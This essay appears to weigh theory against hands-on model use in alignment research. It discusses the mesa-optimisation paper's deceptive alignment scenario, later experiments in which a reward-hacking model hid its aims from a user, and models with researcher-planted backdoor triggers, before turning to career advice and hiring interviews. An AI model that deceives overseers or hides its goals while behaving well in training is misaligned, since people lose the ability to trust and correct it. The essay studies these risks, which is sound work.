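The paper's toy example is an agent that learns to reach doors in a maze. If every door in training is red, "go to the door" and "go to the red thing" earn the same reward, so training can't favour the intended rule. The difference appears only when the doors are blue and the maze contains other red objects. Inner alignment is the problem of making the learned objective match the training objective, and outer alignment is the problem of making the training objective match what people want.

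Prompting could not have directly produced this definition, because whether a system is an optimiser depends, as Hubinger and colleagues insist, on its internal structure and not on its behaviour. The definition needed no advanced mathematics, only an elementary understanding of training and published work showing that networks can learn to run optimisation procedures. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions under which mesa-optimisers arise are very poorly understood, so they present them as a possibility without saying how likely they are.

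The concept was also useful to heavy users of language models. janus needed it for the simulator argument, which covers only models that are "inner-aligned". The simulator concept, one of the best-known to come out of long use of these models, therefore depends on a concept that came from theory.

### What later experiments say about deception

The paper's most worrying case is deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimiser understands the training objective but pursues it only as a means to another end. It would behave well as long as doing so served that end.

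Later experiments found behaviour that resembles this, but none of those on the persona idea demonstrates every part of it. MacDiarmid's reward-hacking model deceived a user about its aims by hiding its goal of getting reward. But the training had rewarded cheating, so that goal is roughly what we would expect the model to learn, and nothing suggests that it had scored well in order to protect a different one. A persona that cheats and lies would explain the result without any internal search.

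Betley's model with the trigger phrase, like the maze full of red doors, shows how little a clean test result can mean, but the researchers put the trigger in the data themselves. Dubiński's models are a little closer to the worry, because nobody intended their misalignment to stay hidden. But even their bad answers are better explained by the prompt's similarity to the training data than by a plan.

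The 2019 paper correctly warned that good behaviour in training and testing doesn't reveal which rule a model has learned. Its account of how a model might come to deceive people still needs evidence from inside a network. Treating any lie by a chatbot as confirmation would repeat janus's mistake of inferring a favoured cause from a behaviour.

This case refutes the strong claim that nobody can do good conceptual work without long experience of models. It is weaker evidence against milder versions of the claim, because almost nobody outside OpenAI could have had long experience of a capable language model in June 2019. Researchers could hardly choose between prompting and theory then. The two routes did not stay separate for long. In the post on mode collapse, janus thanks Hubinger for discussions. The routes also seem to lead to different kinds of concepts. Theory produced a distinction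 between two rules that look the same from outside, while people who worked with models named things that had been visible but that nobody had been looking for.

### Advice to conceptual researchers

*AGI safety career advice* (Ngo, 2023) makes the most explicit case for practical work. Ngo argues that even theoretically minded people should plan to interact with models regularly and learn to code, and that junior researchers should assume conceptual work is useless "until it cashes out in writing code or proving theorems". He makes an exception for threat modelling, the study of how AI might lead to catastrophe, though he finds most of that too vague as well.

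Ngo advises that first-year undergraduate mathematics is enough to start research on deep learning, and that coding matters much more. To him, only alignment theory, his term for the search for formal frameworks, seems to require exceptional mathematical skill and a deep understanding of learning theory. He also lists work on the simulator idea among the directions that newcomers overrate, so he presumably would not consider janus's success a reason to copy janus's method.

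TsviBT gives nearly the opposite advice in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, which is recent enough that its readers mention GPT-5. TsviBT doesn't ask for machine-learning experience, and advises newcomers to invent complete proposals for safe AI and find the fundamental reason each one fails. They should do this five or ten times as often as they otherwise would, and also question basic concepts such as truth and goodness. TsviBT compares most current alignment research to ancient Greeks trying to reach the moon by drawing better sketches of it.

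Ngo and TsviBT disagree mainly about the problem, and in particular about whether to assume that future systems will resemble today's models. If they will, working regularly with today's models is an obvious way to correct mistaken ideas. TsviBT doesn't make that assumption, and without it, working with current models could just as easily teach the wrong lessons. Both positions are judgements. Ngo supports his with examples of research he admires, while TsviBT, who has worked on the problem for about a decade, says openly that the advice comes "without evidence or justification".

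### What employers look for

Interviews about hiring come closer to data, although they record what employers want rather than what makes concepts good. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues reported on 31 interviews for MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers. They sorted researchers into Iterators, who run experiments quickly, Amplifiers, who manage and communicate, and Connectors, who link theory to experiment through original ideas. Their examples of Connectors include Christiano, Shlegeris, Hubinger and Turner. They noted that most Connectors can still design and run experiments.

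Few organisations wanted another Connector, partly because small organisations usually exist to pursue the ideas of the Connector who founded them. One interviewee, asked about hiring another "big ideas" person, said the ideas would have to be really good. Conceptual work could still be valuable despite this low demand, which may only mean that an organisation needs one agenda and many people to carry it out.

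The interviewees' account of how Connectors develop is more relevant to the general claim. They repeatedly said that study and experiments were not enough. Good Connectors also knew the literature well and argued regularly with people who would challenge their ideas. A theorist who lacks that knowledge of the literature and regular criticism might gain little from more practical familiarity or machine-learning knowledge.

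The newer evidence is more limited. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025, and calls the result a synthesis of impressions, "not a quantitative study". Technical employers still wanted deeper machine-learning training and the ability to navigate a large codebase. They said the hardest skill to cultivate was research taste, the ability to pick promising questions without constant guidance. The reported gaps don't include too little time spent prompting models, but it isn't clear whether the interviewers asked about that.

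Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over the routine running of experiments. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* gives a reason to expect experimental work to be automated first, since it presents research that experiments and formal methods can check as the most promising kind to automate. If so, theorists may be able to delegate model training, but it would still be useful for them to know which training run would distinguish between two explanations.

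A reader asked MATS Research how well the 2024 findings had held up. MATS replied that nobody had explicitly assessed this, but that the findings seemed "directionally correct".
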